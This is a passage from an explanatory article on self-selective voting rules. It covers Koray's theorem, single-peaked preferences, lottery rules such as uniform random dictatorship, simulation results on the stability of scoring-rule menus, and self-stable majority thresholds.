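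Koray and Slinko derive a similar result from their own theorem, using the norm that permits only options somebody ranks first. The only rivals needed are then the dictatorships of the group's own members. In their version one more rule survives, which chooses a particular voter's least favorite among everybody's first choices. That rule depends on more of the voter's ballot than the first choice, so it is not tops-only in the usual sense, which may be why Koray and Unel's result does not include it.

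Altuntaş studied a different list of rules, one for each fraction q. An option is a *q-Condorcet winner* if at least a fraction q of the voters prefer it to each other option in turn, so a higher q is more demanding. The rule for q chooses a q-Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise chooses the first option in a fixed order. Altuntaş proves that each of these rules selects itself over a more demanding one, but sometimes selects a more lenient one over itself.

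The rejections are due more to the fallback than to majority voting. In Altuntaş's example, five voters have no Condorcet winner, so the majority version falls back on option 1. The version that needs only a third of the voters chooses option 2, which all five prefer to option 1. The general proof also relies on a fallback that everybody dislikes. These particular rejections would disappear with a better fallback.

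*Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* also lists a 2024 paper by Kerman and Koray among the works that escape the impossibility by restricting the rivals.

### Several winners, or a whole ranking

Koray's theorem requires a single winner, so allowing several winners might be another way out. Koray tried this in an unpublished 1998 paper. According to Altuntaş, the result concerns neutral rules that are "top-majoritarian", which roughly means that they follow a majority that agrees on a first choice. If such a rule selects itself at profiles that have a Condorcet winner, it can return only Condorcet winners at those profiles. A profile can have more than one, because an even number of voters can tie. The largest rule of this kind is the Condorcet rule, which returns all of them.

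Koray and Slinko describe this as a rediscovery of the Condorcet rule that yields no new interesting examples. The rediscovery is unsurprising, since any majority-based rule that fails to choose the Condorcet winner rejects itself. Letting rules return several winners does not change that, and the result gives no guidance for cases without a Condorcet winner.

Hermida-Rivera notes that *Hyper-stable social welfare functions* (Lainé, Özkes and Sanver, 2016) extended self-selection to rules that return a full ranking of the options. Koray's way of deriving preferences over rules does not carry over directly to these rules. Suppose a voter ranks *a* over *b* over *c*, one rule returns the ranking *a*, *c*, *b*, and another returns *b*, *a*, *c*. Each result reverses one pair, and the voter's ballot does not show which result the voter prefers. A theory of self-selection for rankings therefore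 needs a further assumption about how voters compare them.

Koray and Slinko also mention Barberà and Beviá's *Self-Selection Consistent Functions* (2002), which they say considers their idea from a different perspective.

### When opinions lie along a line

Limiting the voters' preferences works better. Suppose five members of a library committee are choosing a closing time, and their preferences are single-peaked. Their favorites are 5, 6, 7, 9 and 9 o'clock. Plurality chooses 9, with two votes. But the middle favorite, 7, beats every other hour, because the members whose favorites are 5, 6 and 7 prefer it to any later hour, and those whose favorites are 7, 9 and 9 prefer it to any earlier one.

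The same reasoning holds for any odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences. The voter with the middle peak and everyone to one side of it form a majority, so the middle peak is the Condorcet winner. Circles like the one in the nine-voter example cannot arise.

A Condorcet-consistent rule therefore always selects itself in such a group. As in the nineteen-voter example, its choice beats every other option one-on-one, so no rival rule can defeat it. If a rival also chooses the middle peak, the voters are indifferent and can break the tie in the existing rule's favor. Plurality does not always select itself. If the library committee uses plurality to choose between plurality and a Condorcet-consistent rule, plurality loses 3 votes to 2.

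Ünel showed that other rules also choose themselves. Suppose the committee always closes at the earliest hour that any member favors, which is 5 here, and chooses among rules in the same way, ordering them by the hours they choose. The member who favors 5 likes this rule best, and nobody's favorite rule on the menu can choose an earlier hour, so the rule chooses itself. The same argument applies to rules that choose the second-earliest favorite hour or the latest. Bhattacharya (2019) also studies single-peaked preferences, using a condition called constitutional consistency that Hermida-Rivera describes as closely related to self-selection.

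Self-selection alone thus gives the committee no reason to prefer the middle hour to the earliest, but neutrality does. Picking the earliest hour requires knowing which end of the line is which, and a neutral rule cannot use that information. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* proves a more general result for groups whose opinions always produce a Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats every rival without a tie. For these groups, whether or not the options lie on a line, the Condorcet rule is the only unanimous, neutral and anonymous rule that is universally self-selective.

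The proof first shows that such a rule must follow the majority between two options. Suppose that among five voters it chooses *x* over *y*, although only two prefer *x*. Add a third option *z*:

| | 2 voters | 1 voter | 2 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | x | y | y |
| Second | y | x | z |
| Worst | z | z | x |

Self-selection and unanimity imply that the rule is efficient, so it cannot choose *z*, since everyone prefers *y* to *z*. By independence, it cannot choose *y* either, because it would then have to choose *y* over *x* once *z* is removed. So it chooses *x*, and must also choose *x* over *z*. But three voters prefer *x* to *z* and two prefer *z* to *x*, so the rule follows the majority here, whereas it followed the minority in the earlier three-to-two split. A rule whose outcome doesn't depend on the names of voters or options cannot do both.

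Once the rule follows the majority between two options, it must also choose the Condorcet winner, or it would reject itself in favor of a rule that did.

However, a single voter who disagrees about the line can be enough to destroy this guarantee. In the nine-voter example, eight of the voters have single-peaked preferences if the options lie in the order *x*, *y*, *z*. The ninth ranks *z* over *x* over *y*. If that voter swapped *x* and *y*, then *y* would beat both other options, and a Condorcet-consistent rule would select itself from every menu. With the ninth voter's actual ranking, the majority preferences form a cycle, and every majority-based rule rejects itself.

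## Rules that use lotteries

Koray's theorem covers only rules that always select a definite winner. A rule could instead give several options a chance of winning and then draw lots, which allows many more rules.

Anonymous and neutral rules already have to break some ties by chance. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2022) reports a result by the economist Hervé Moulin showing that this is necessary exactly when the number of options is a sum of divisors of the number of voters, using only divisors greater than 1. With two options, such ties can occur for every even number of voters. With nineteen voters, they first become possible at nineteen options, because 19 is prime. They are always possible when there are as many options as voters. The rules in Koray's theory must work for any number of options, so they have to allow for such ties however large the group is.

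Hermida-Rivera therefore adapted Koray's test to rules that use chance. Such a rule is equivalent to a lottery over rules that don't. For instance, *uniform random dictatorship* draws one voter at random, with equal chances, and adopts that voter's first choice. This is the same as drawing at random from the voters' dictatorships, the rules that always adopt one particular voter's first choice. Suppose a group uses its rule to choose from a menu of rules that don't use chance. The rule is *self-equivalent* if this vote can return a lottery over the menu that is equivalent to the rule itself.

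Let F be a neutral rule, and let F(R)(x) be the probability that F gives option x at profile R. Let δ be a lottery over finitely many neutral deterministic rules, with δ(G) the probability of drawing rule G. The lottery amounts to F if F = Σ δ(G)G, meaning that it gives every option the same probability as F at every profile. F is self-equivalent if, for each profile R, some δ that amounts to F meets this condition: for every finite menu M of neutral deterministic rules that includes all the rules δ might draw, R has a dual profile Q on M at which F(Q)(G) = δ(G) for every G in M. As in Koray's test, the condition only has to hold for one way of breaking the voters' ties.

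Hermida-Rivera proves that uniform random dictatorship is the only self-equivalent rule that is also anonymous, neutral, efficient and *monotonic*. For lottery rules, these conditions apply to each option's chance of winning. Efficiency means that an option has no chance if there is another option that every voter prefers to it. Monotonicity means that an option's chance does not fall when voters change their ballots, as long as each voter keeps it above every option they used to rank below it.

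### A draw that returns itself

Hermida-Rivera illustrates the test with four voters:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | x | y | z | y |
| Second | y | z | x | z |
| Worst | z | x | y | x |

Uniform random dictatorship gives *y* a chance of 1/2 and the other two options 1/4 each. Suppose the voters use it on a menu that contains their four dictatorships and any other rules that don't involve chance. No rule can give a voter anything better than their favorite option, so each voter can rank their own dictatorship first. Each dictatorship is then chosen with probability 1/4, which is uniform random dictatorship again. With n voters, the probability is 1/n.

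Plurality fails on the same profile. It chooses *y*, which has two first places, so any lottery that amounts to plurality can only draw rules that choose *y* here. If the group also considers one rival rule that chooses *x*, voters 1 and 3 rank it first because they prefer *x* to *y*, while voters 2 and 4 each give first place to a rule that chooses *y*. The rival at least ties for the most first places, and it wins outright if voters 2 and 4 name different rules. Plurality thus gives *x* no chance when the group votes on the options, but at least an even chance when it votes on the rules.

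The Borda rule also chooses *y* and also fails. Two voters rank the rival above every other rule on the menu and two rank it below all of them, so its score is exactly average. The other rules can all have a chance of winning only if they tie with one another. Their shared score is then also the average, so the rival ties with them.

Whether uniform random dictatorship chooses itself depends on how voters break ties. Voters 2 and 4 both want *y*, so each is indifferent between a dictatorship by voter 2 and one by voter 4. If both ranked voter 2's dictatorship first, the draw would select it with probability 1/2 and voter 4's with probability 0. The present decision would be unaffected, but voter 4 would have no say in later ones. Self-equivalence requires only that the voters *could* break their ties in a way that preserves the rule.

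### Why no other rule passes

Hermida-Rivera begins the proof by showing that a neutral, monotonic and self-equivalent rule satisfies a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, in which deleting options with no chance of winning leaves the other options' chances unchanged.

The argument compares two menus of rules, one for the profile before the deletion and one for the profile after it. Each surviving option has as many rules choosing it on one menu as on the other, and no rule chooses a deleted option. The voters then rank the two menus in the same way, apart from the order of rules that choose the same option. By monotonicity, reordering those rules can only shift chances among them, so the rules that choose a given option have the same total chance in both votes. Self-equivalence makes that total equal to the option's own chance, so the option's chance is the same before and after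 the deletion.

The next step is to show that deleting *any* options never lowers the chances of those that remain, a property called *regularity*. If every voter first moves the options to be deleted to the bottom of the ballot, the chances of the other options do not fall, by monotonicity. Everyone now prefers the other options to the ones at the bottom, so by efficiency the bottom options have no chance of being chosen. By independence, deleting them does not change the chances of the rest.

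The rest of the proof measures the influence of each group of voters by its *weight*, which is the chance that an option wins a two-option vote when exactly the members of that group prefer it. In a vote among more options, an option's chance of winning is at least the weight of the voters who rank it first. To check this for an option *x*, add a new option *w* that *x*'s supporters rank second and everyone else ranks first. Every other option is now below *w* on every ballot, so only *x* and *w* can win, and *x*'s chance equals its supporters' weight. By regularity, deleting *w* cannot lower *x*'s chance.

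Now split the voters into three groups whose rankings form Condorcet's circle:

| | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | x | y | z |
| Second | y | z | x |
| Worst | z | x | y |

If *y* drops out, only the first group prefers *x* to *z*, so *x*'s chance becomes the first group's weight. By regularity, *x*'s chance was no higher before, and because the first group ranks *x* first, it was no lower. The same holds for the other two options and their groups. The three options' chances add up to 1, so the three groups' weights do too. In a two-option vote, the first two groups together have a weight of 1 minus the third group's weight, which equals the sum of their separate weights.

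A group's weight is therefore the sum of its members' weights, and efficiency gives the group of all voters a weight of 1. An option's chance then equals the total weight of the voters who rank it first, because these minimum chances already add up to 1. Anonymity makes every voter's weight 1/n. In a rule without chance, every weight is 0 or 1, so one voter has all the weight and is a dictator, as in Koray's theorem.

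Hermida-Rivera says parts of this argument closely follow Peleg and Pattanaik (1986). *Distribution of Power under Stochastic Social Choice Rules*, their paper, showed that regularity, efficiency and a version of Arrow's independence condition lead to random dictatorships, in which some voters may be more likely than others to be chosen as dictator.

### Gibbard's result and the role of monotonicity

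The same rule had already appeared in work on voters who lie. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, called a lottery rule strategy-proof if no voter can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, for any utilities consistent with their true one. He proved that every such rule is a mixture of rules that each either depend on a single voter's ballot or can choose between only two fixed options.

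One lottery rule draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. It is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody gains by lying about their preferences, but it can be inefficient, because the winner may be an option that everyone likes less than a third one. When there are at least three options, the only rules that are both strategy-proof and efficient are random dictatorships, which pick a voter with fixed probabilities and adopt that voter's favorite option. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein. If the rule must also be anonymous, treating all voters alike, each voter has the same chance of being picked.

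Hermida-Rivera's theorem overlaps with this result because, according to *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (2025), this kind of monotonicity is equivalent to strategy-proofness when voters can have any strict ranking. With three or more options, anonymity, efficiency and monotonicity therefore imply uniform random dictatorship, even without self-equivalence.

Self-equivalence is needed only for votes between two options. A rule that uses simple majority for two options and uniform random dictatorship for three or more meets the other four conditions but is not self-equivalent. Suppose two of three voters prefer *x* to *y*. The rule chooses *x* for certain, so any equivalent lottery over rules can draw only rules that choose *x* here. But on a menu of three or more rules, one of which chooses *y*, the third voter ranks that rule first, and it wins with probability 1/3.

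Monotonicity is thus a much stronger requirement than it sounds, and some appealing lottery rules do not meet it. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017) discusses *maximal lotteries*, which choose the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise, they set the options' chances so that, on average, at least as many voters prefer the drawn option to any given alternative as prefer that alternative to the drawn option. In the nine-voter example, the maximal lottery gives *x* a 60% chance, and *y* and *z* 20% each.

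Maximal lotteries achieve much of what self-equivalence is meant to secure. If the nine voters used a maximal lottery to choose among plurality, the Borda rule and runoff, it would select plurality with probability 60% and each of the other two with probability 20%. Those rules stand for *x*, *y* and *z*, so voting on the rules gives the same probabilities as voting on the options. This also holds for larger menus, because adding clones of one option doesn't change the probabilities of the others.

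But maximal lotteries are not monotonic. If one of the four voters who rank *x* over *y* over *z* swaps *y* and *z*, each option's chance becomes one third, so the chance of *x* falls from 60% to 33% although nobody ranks it lower. A voter whose true ranking is *x* over *z* over *y* can therefore gain by reporting *x* over *y* over *z*. For those who can accept these flaws, maximal lotteries are an alternative to drawing a dictator.

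### What the draw costs

Suppose five committee members each want to meet in their own town, and all five rank the same central town second. The central town beats each of the others by 4 votes to 1. Uniform random dictatorship gives each member's own town a 20% chance and the central town no chance. If each member values their own town at 1, the central town at 0.8 and any other at 0, the draw has an expected value of 0.2 for each member, while the central town is worth 0.8 to each.

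The draw is still efficient in Hermida-Rivera's sense, which compares options one at a time, because no option is better for everyone than somebody's favorite. Gibbard also considered a stricter condition, that no other lottery be better for everyone. With at least three options, the only strategy-proof rules that meet it are ordinary dictatorships. His proof uses a compromise like the central town. He called drawing a ballot from a hat "unattractive" and considered all mixtures of his two kinds of rule grossly defective for making community decisions.

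Brandt views the draw more favorably, because it gives every voter an equal chance of deciding and so is fair, unlike a fixed dictatorship. If two of three voters prefer *a* to *b*, majority rule never satisfies the third, while the draw does so a third of the time. But on average, a voter gets their way with probability 5/9 under the draw and 2/3 under majority rule. The draw can also choose an option that most voters strongly oppose. In the nineteen-voter example, its most likely result is *d*, with a chance of 6 in 19, even though thirteen voters rank *d* last. Ozkes and Sanver, in *Uniform Random Dictatorship*, similarly describe the method as fair before the draw but unable to produce a compromise after it.

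The method has a further problem when voters can rank options equally, because the drawn voter may have several favorites. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of the method to allow ties is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker notion of strategy-proofness.

The draw counts only first choices, which is why it survives a vote on the rules and also why it misses the compromise. Hermida-Rivera's menus contain only rules without chance, so the committee never compares the draw as a whole with a rival. If it compared the draw with a Condorcet-consistent rule, which chooses the central town, all five members would prefer that rule. Uniform random dictatorship would then choose the rival over itself, whichever ballot was drawn. Hermida-Rivera notes that if the test required a rule to choose itself with certainty,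 dictatorships would be the only neutral and unanimous rules to pass, as in Koray's theorem.

How often the group draws also matters. If it draws a rule once and keeps it, one member becomes a permanent dictator, and a dictatorship always selects itself. Over ten decisions, that member would make all ten, while a separate draw each time would usually let several members decide. Each member has the same chance of making any given decision either way, so self-equivalence does not distinguish between a single draw and repeated draws.

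Hermida-Rivera concludes that a society that wants a stable rule and accepts the four other conditions must either use uniform random dictatorship or use a different rule to decide whether to change its rule. It could also give up monotonicity, as maximal lotteries suggest, but a separate rule for changing the rule is far more familiar. Such a rule can be unavoidable in a referendum, because a country that elects its parliament by proportional representation cannot divide the answer to a yes-or-no question in proportion to the votes.

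## How often common voting rules select themselves

In Koray's theorem, a rule fails if it rejects itself at even one profile with one menu. Such cases might be rare, and a group choosing among a few familiar rules may care more about how often they arise. Their frequency depends on which rules are on the menu and how likely each profile is.

A menu is *stable* if at every profile at least one of its rules selects itself. This condition is much weaker than Koray's, because different rules can select themselves at different profiles, and the rule that does so need not be the one the group is using. Nicolas Houy used a stricter version, in which exactly one rule must select itself.

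A menu of two rules is trivially stable if both settle two-option contests by majority and the number of voters is odd. Both rules then choose whichever rule the majority prefers, so that rule selects itself. A menu of majority-based rules can therefore be unstable only if it has at least three members.

### Two probability models

Theorists mostly use two models of how likely each profile is. Under *impartial culture*, each voter's ranking is drawn independently, with every ranking equally likely. Under *impartial anonymous culture*, every possible set of totals for how many voters hold each ranking is equally likely.

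Impartial culture and impartial anonymous culture can give quite different probabilities. With three voters and two options, there are eight possible profiles, which are equally likely under impartial culture. The voters are unanimous in two of them, so the probability of unanimity is 1/4. Under impartial anonymous culture, the number of voters who prefer the first option is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The voters are unanimous in two of these four cases, so the probability is 1/2.

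With three options there are six possible rankings, and 41 voters can divide among them in 1,370,754 ways. Impartial anonymous culture gives each division the same weight, including very lopsided ones. Impartial culture makes lopsided divisions extremely unlikely in a large electorate, where each ranking gets close to a sixth of the voters and almost every vote between two options is nearly tied.

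### Borda, plurality and antiplurality

Diss, Louichi and colleagues, in *On the stability of a scoring rules set under the IAC hypothesis*, studied a menu of the Borda rule, plurality and antiplurality, with three options and very many voters. They used impartial anonymous culture and, like Koray, assumed that voters rank the rules by the options those rules would choose. At least one rule selects itself in 98.17% of divisions under one way of handling ties between rules, and in all divisions under another.

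The 98.17% breaks down as follows:

| What the rules choose | Share of divisions | Rules that select themselves |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 52.3% | All three |
| Borda and plurality agree, antiplurality differs | 30.1% | None in 1.8%, at least one in 28.3% |
| Borda and antiplurality agree, plurality differs | 16.4% | At least one |
| All three differ | 1.2% | All three |

More than half of the total thus comes from cases where the choice of rule makes no difference. Every voter is indifferent among the rules in these cases, and Diss and colleagues let the existing rule win the tie. The menu fails in 3.8% of the divisions where the rules disagree.

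With three options, any option that wins under both plurality and antiplurality also wins under the Borda count. Plurality gives 1, 0 and 0 points for first, second and third place, antiplurality can be scored as 1, 1 and 0, and Borda gives 2, 1 and 0. An option's Borda score is therefore the sum of its scores under the other two rules.

### A profile where no rule selects itself

Diss and colleagues illustrate the failure with 41 voters:

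| | 10 voters | 10 voters | 10 voters | 8 voters | 3 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | a | c | c | b |
| Second | b | c | a | b | c |
| Worst | c | b | b | a | a |

The scores are:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 20 | 3 | 18 |
| Borda | 50 | 24 | 49 |
| Antiplurality | 30 | 21 | 31 |

Plurality and Borda choose *a*, and antiplurality chooses *c*. (The working paper prints *b* as antiplurality's choice, but its own scoring gives *c*.) The 21 voters who prefer *c* to *a* therefore rank antiplurality above the other two rules, and the remaining 20 rank it below them. All 41 voters are indifferent between plurality and Borda.

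If a voter is indifferent between two of the three rules, one convention for awarding points by rank is to treat the tied rules as sharing a single place. Under all three rules, each voter then gives 1 point to whatever they rank first and 0 to whatever they rank last. Antiplurality gets 21 points and the other two get 20 each, so all three rules choose antiplurality, which therefore selects itself.

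This convention makes the menu stable at every profile. When the rules split two against one, the convention turns the vote into a simple majority contest between the two sides, and at least one rule on the winning side selects itself.

The other convention keeps each rule's own points and divides them equally among tied rules. Under Borda, for example, two rules tied for first place share the 2 points for first and the 1 point for second, so each gets 1.5. The three counts are then:

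| Rule used to count | Points for antiplurality | Points for Borda | Points for plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 21 | 10 | 10 |
| Borda | 42 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Antiplurality | 21 | 30.5 | 30.5 |

Plurality and Borda both choose antiplurality, while antiplurality produces a tie between the other two. None of the three selects itself, so a group that always adopted the rule its current rule chose would keep switching.

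Borda and plurality fail to select themselves because a majority prefers another option to the one they chose. Antiplurality chose the Condorcet winner, *c*, which a majority prefers to each of the other two options (it also beats *b*, by 28 to 13). Antiplurality still fails to select itself because of how it treats tied rules.

### Why antiplurality has to be the odd one out

Suppose two of the three rules choose the same option and the remaining rule chooses another. Let s be the share of voters who prefer the odd rule's option. If tied rules divide their points equally, then:

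- plurality chooses the odd rule if s is above 1/3, because the other two split their supporters' points;
- Borda chooses it if s is above 1/2;
- antiplurality chooses it only if s is above 2/3, because the odd rule's supporters have to split their one last place between two opponents.

So plurality is biased toward the odd rule and antiplurality is biased against it. When plurality is itself the odd rule, it selects itself, setting aside exact ties, because the plurality winner of three options always has at least a third of the first places, which makes s at least 1/3.

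When antiplurality is the odd rule, its bias works against it. It never selects itself, because at least a third of the voters rank plurality's choice first and so s cannot be above 2/3. Borda selects itself if s is below 1/2, and no rule does if s is above 1/2. The menu therefore has no rule that selects itself exactly when Borda and plurality agree, antiplurality chooses something else, and a majority prefers antiplurality's choice.

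To find how often this happens, Diss and colleagues counted the ways to divide the voters among the six possible rankings. Each condition, such as "*a* has a higher Borda score than *b*", is a linear inequality in the numbers of voters who hold each ranking. Together, the inequalities define a solid with flat faces, and the divisions that satisfy them are the points inside it with whole-number coordinates. Formulas called Ehrhart polynomials count these points.

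When the number of voters, n, is large, there are about n<sup>5</sup>/120 divisions. Borda and plurality choose *a* while antiplurality chooses *b* in about 13n<sup>5</sup>/31,104 of them, or 5.0%. Adding the conditions for failure leaves about 79n<sup>5</sup>/3,110,400, or 0.30%. Two different options can be assigned to the two sides in six ways, so the total is 1.83%.

The same breakdown gives some idea of how often each rule selects itself, which matters more than stability to a group that already has a rule. Under the equal-split convention, antiplurality fails to select itself whenever it is the odd rule. It always succeeds otherwise, because if more than two thirds of the voters preferred plurality's choice, Borda would have chosen it too. Antiplurality therefore selects itself in only 69.9% of divisions, even though the menu as a whole passes 98% of the time. Plurality selects itself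 in at least 69.9% of divisions, and Borda in at least 81.8%.

The result for the 41 voters changes again under Koray's more generous test, which a rule passes if at least one way of breaking the ties favors it. If every voter ranks Borda just above plurality, Borda gets 61 points to antiplurality's 42 and selects itself. Plurality and antiplurality fail the test however the ties are broken. The same tie-break makes Borda self-selective in every case where the equal-split convention leaves no self-selective rule, because under this tie-break Borda beats antiplurality whenever s is below 2/3.

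The same ballots therefore produce one self-selective rule, none, or a different one, depending on how ties are handled. The 1.83% mostly reflects what happens when scoring rules have to count near-copies, so it is hard to read as a measure of how often opinions make this menu unstable.

### When voters rank the rules directly

In Koray's model a dictatorship always selects itself, but Diss and colleagues mention a real case that does not fit. After Franco's death, King Juan Carlos of Spain asked for a new constitution to establish democracy. A ruler who prefers majority rule for its own sake can use dictatorial power to end the dictatorship.

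Diss and Merlin (2010) took this other view of voters' preferences in *On the stability of a triplet of scoring rules*. They studied the same three rules but assumed that voters' rankings of the rules follow impartial culture, as if the rules were three more options, rather than deriving them from voters' rankings of the options. In a large electorate, at least one rule then selects itself with probability 84.49%.

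The figure is lower because a rule always selects itself when all three rules agree, and when they disagree, no rule selects itself in exactly a third of cases. For example, suppose Borda and plurality choose one rule and antiplurality chooses another. The menu then has no self-selecting rule only if Borda and plurality both choose antiplurality, and their shared choice is equally likely to be any of the three rules. Under impartial culture, the three rules disagree about 46.5% of the time, so no rule selects itself about 15.5% of the time.

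Diss, Louichi and colleagues (2012), in *An example of probability computations under the IAC assumption*, compared the two kinds of voter under impartial anonymous culture. For voters who do not judge rules by their outcomes, the probability is 84.10%, almost the same as under impartial culture. Whether voters judge rules by their outcomes therefore affects this probability far more than the choice between the two probability models does.

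Rules are more likely to select themselves when voters judge them by their outcomes, because the vote on rules is then much like the vote on options. When the three rules choose three different options, each rule selects itself, as all four did with the nineteen voters. If voters' rankings of the rules are unrelated to their rankings of the options, the option a rule chooses has no bearing on whether it selects itself.

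But random rankings are a poor model of principled voters. People who care about fairness or simplicity would probably agree on some comparisons, and a committee in which nearly everyone dislikes antiplurality does not resemble a random draw. The 84% is better understood as what chance alone would produce.

### Manipulation, runoff and Copeland's rule

Self-selection may also be related to strategic voting. Diss's *Strategic manipulability of self-selective social choice rules* (2013 working paper, published as an article in 2015) considered three-option elections under Borda, plurality and *Copeland's rule*, which chooses the option that wins the most one-on-one majority votes. Borda was more vulnerable than the other two to manipulation by a group of voters. Plurality seemed more vulnerable to manipulation by a single voter once the electorate passed a certain size. Both kinds of manipulation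 became much less likely when Diss required the rules to be self-selective.

The example with 41 voters shows how the two can be connected. Under plurality, the three voters who rank *b* first can elect *c*, which they prefer to *a*, by voting for *c* instead. Under Borda, two of the voters who rank *c* over *a* over *b* can elect *c* by moving *a* to last place, which cuts *a*'s score from 50 to 48. On a menu of Diss's three rules, Copeland's rule would choose *c*, and under the equal-split convention Borda and plurality would both choose Copeland's rule over themselves. Requiring Borda and plurality to select themselves would exclude this profile.

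More generally, if plurality loses a one-on-one vote to another rule, a majority prefers that rule's choice to the plurality winner. That majority could have elected its preferred option by voting for it. So voters can manipulate plurality at some of the profiles where it fails to select itself. The requirement sets aside some of the situations in which voters would gain by lying, but it doesn't make plurality's ballots or counting more secure.

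There seem to be no published figures for how often menus that include runoff or Copeland's rule are stable. Diss and colleagues describe both rules as open cases, and the literature review in *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* lists only the two studies of Borda, plurality and antiplurality on this question.

Copeland's rule is Condorcet-consistent, so it selects itself whenever there is a Condorcet winner, as long as ties go to the existing rule. With three options and a large electorate, a Condorcet winner exists with probability of about 91.2% under impartial culture and 93.75% under impartial anonymous culture. Any menu that includes Copeland's rule therefore contains a self-selective rule at least that often. No such lower bound applies to runoff, which can eliminate the Condorcet winner before the second round, as it did with the nineteen voters.

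### What the models suggest about real electorates

Neither model is meant to describe an actual electorate. Impartial culture makes almost every large election a near tie, but some real elections are landslides. Impartial anonymous culture allows landslides, but it has no parties, no left-right divide, and no reason for a voter who ranks one candidate first to rank a similar candidate second.

This matters because the menu can fail only when the rules disagree. Mousseau, Surugue and Wilczynski note that earlier work found that voting rules are fairly unlikely to agree under impartial culture. They find that large families of rules agree much more often when preferences are single-peaked, which they consider typically more realistic. Regenwetter and colleagues also found agreement among voting rules in data from real elections.

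*How Likely Are Two Voting Rules Different?* proves, however, that if the points of two scoring rules differ by more than a change of scale, the probability that the rules pick different winners does not shrink to zero as the number of voters grows, no matter how similar the rules are. The proof covers a variety of statistical models, including impartial culture.

Single-peaked preferences remove the problem completely for the menu that Diss and colleagues studied. Suppose three options lie along a line. Nobody ranks the middle one last, so antiplurality chooses it as long as each of the other two is last on at least one ballot. The menu can fail only if Borda and plurality both choose an end option while a majority prefers the middle, a combination that single-peaked preferences rule out.

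But that cannot happen, because voters who prefer the end option to the middle must rank the end option first and the middle second, so each gives the end option exactly 1 more Borda point. Voters who prefer the middle give it at least 1 more point than the end option. Borda can therefore choose the end option only if a majority prefers it to the middle. So with three options on a line, at least one of the three rules always selects itself, even under the equal-split convention.

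Diss and colleagues conclude that instability is rare or absent in three-candidate elections. That seems right for their menu, though perhaps too cautious where voters' opinions fall along a single line. The implications for other menus are less clear. Every failure they found requires Borda and plurality to agree and antiplurality to differ, and few electorates would consider antiplurality. Without it, the menu has only two rules and cannot fail when the number of voters is odd. Adding rules could help or hurt, since a new rule might select itself where the others do not, or might draw votes away from a rule that would otherwise select itself. Diss and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether adding enough scoring rules would produce a stable menu.

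## Majority thresholds that survive a vote under themselves

Plurality, Borda and antiplurality are rules for choosing among several candidates. Constitutions and club charters often set a simpler rule, the number of votes needed to change the status quo. Barbera and Jackson asked which of these thresholds a group would keep if a proposal to replace the threshold had to meet that same threshold.

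### The model

A group of n voters will have to choose between the status quo and some change, such as admitting a new member or going to war. It adopts the change if at least s voters support it. If s is 1, any single voter can bring about the change, and if s is n, the change needs everyone's support. Under simple majority, s is (n + 1)/2 when n is odd and n/2 + 1 when n is even.

The voters choose s before they know what the change will be. Each voter knows only their probability p of favoring it. At the start of a legislative term, for example, a member who likes the existing laws expects to support few of the coming bills and has a low p, while a dissatisfied member has a high p. In the model, the voters' eventual opinions are independent of one another.

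A voter gets a utility of 1 if the group makes the choice that the voter wants, and 0 otherwise, so expected utility is simply the chance of getting one's way. Let P(k) be the probability that exactly k of the *other* voters favor the change. Then a voter's expected utility under threshold s is

U(s) = p[P(s − 1) + … + P(n − 1)] + (1 − p)[P(0) + … + P(s − 1)].

The first half covers the case where the voter turns out to favor the change, which passes if at least s − 1 others also favor it. The second half covers the case where the voter turns out to oppose the change, which fails if no more than s − 1 others favor it.

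A threshold s is self-stable if, for every other threshold s′, fewer than s voters have U(s′) > U(s). Indifferent voters count as content with the existing threshold.

### Why the vote has to come early

The group could also vote on the threshold later, once everyone knows which side they are on, but this would usually leave it unchanged. Only the losing side would want a different threshold, and it would never have enough votes to get one. Suppose nine voters have a threshold of six. If five favor a proposed change, it fails, and those five would like to lower the threshold to five, but that takes six votes. If six favor the change, it passes, and the three opponents are too few to raise the threshold.

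Barbera and Jackson's 2003 working paper makes this argument for every threshold, but it works only for thresholds of at least a majority. If the nine voters had a threshold of 4, and four of them favored the change, the five opponents would have enough votes to raise the threshold to 5 and block the change.

### Which threshold a voter prefers

Raising the threshold from s to s + 1 makes a difference only when exactly s voters favor the change. The formula confirms this, because almost everything cancels:

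U(s + 1) − U(s) = (1 − p)P(s) − pP(s − 1).

The first term is the probability that exactly s voters favor the change and this voter isn't one of them, and the second is the probability that exactly s favor it and this voter is. So the voter only has to consider how likely they are to be a supporter when exactly s voters favor the change. If that probability is above one half, the voter wants s votes to be enough.

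When opinions are independent, the chance that a given voter is among the supporters grows with the number of supporters. The voter's preferred threshold is the smallest number of supporters at which this chance exceeds one half. Each step away from that threshold, in either direction, adds a case in which the group would probably decide against the voter. Preferences over thresholds are therefore single-peaked, a result that Barbera and Jackson credit to a 1972 paper by Badger. If a voter's chance is exactly one half at some number of supporters, the voter likes two neighboring thresholds equally.

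Voters with a higher p are more likely to be among any given number of supporters, so their preferred threshold is never higher than that of voters with a lower p. Barbera and Jackson also prove the stronger result that if one voter prefers the lower of two thresholds, so does everyone with a higher p. A vote between two thresholds therefore always divides the group at some point on the scale from conservatives to reformers.

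The threshold a voter prefers depends on how their p compares with other voters'. If every voter has a p of 0.01, they all prefer simple majority, even though the group is very conservative. When exactly k of the n voters favor a change, each voter has the same chance, k/n, of being one of them. That chance is above one half exactly when k is a majority, so every voter prefers that a change pass only with majority support. The same reasoning applies if every voter has a p of 0.99.

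Simple majority is thus the only self-stable threshold when all voters have the same p and n is odd. When n is even and exactly half the group supports a change, each voter has a one-half chance of being among the supporters. The voters are therefore indifferent between thresholds of n/2 and n/2 + 1, and both are self-stable.

### Simple majority and total satisfaction

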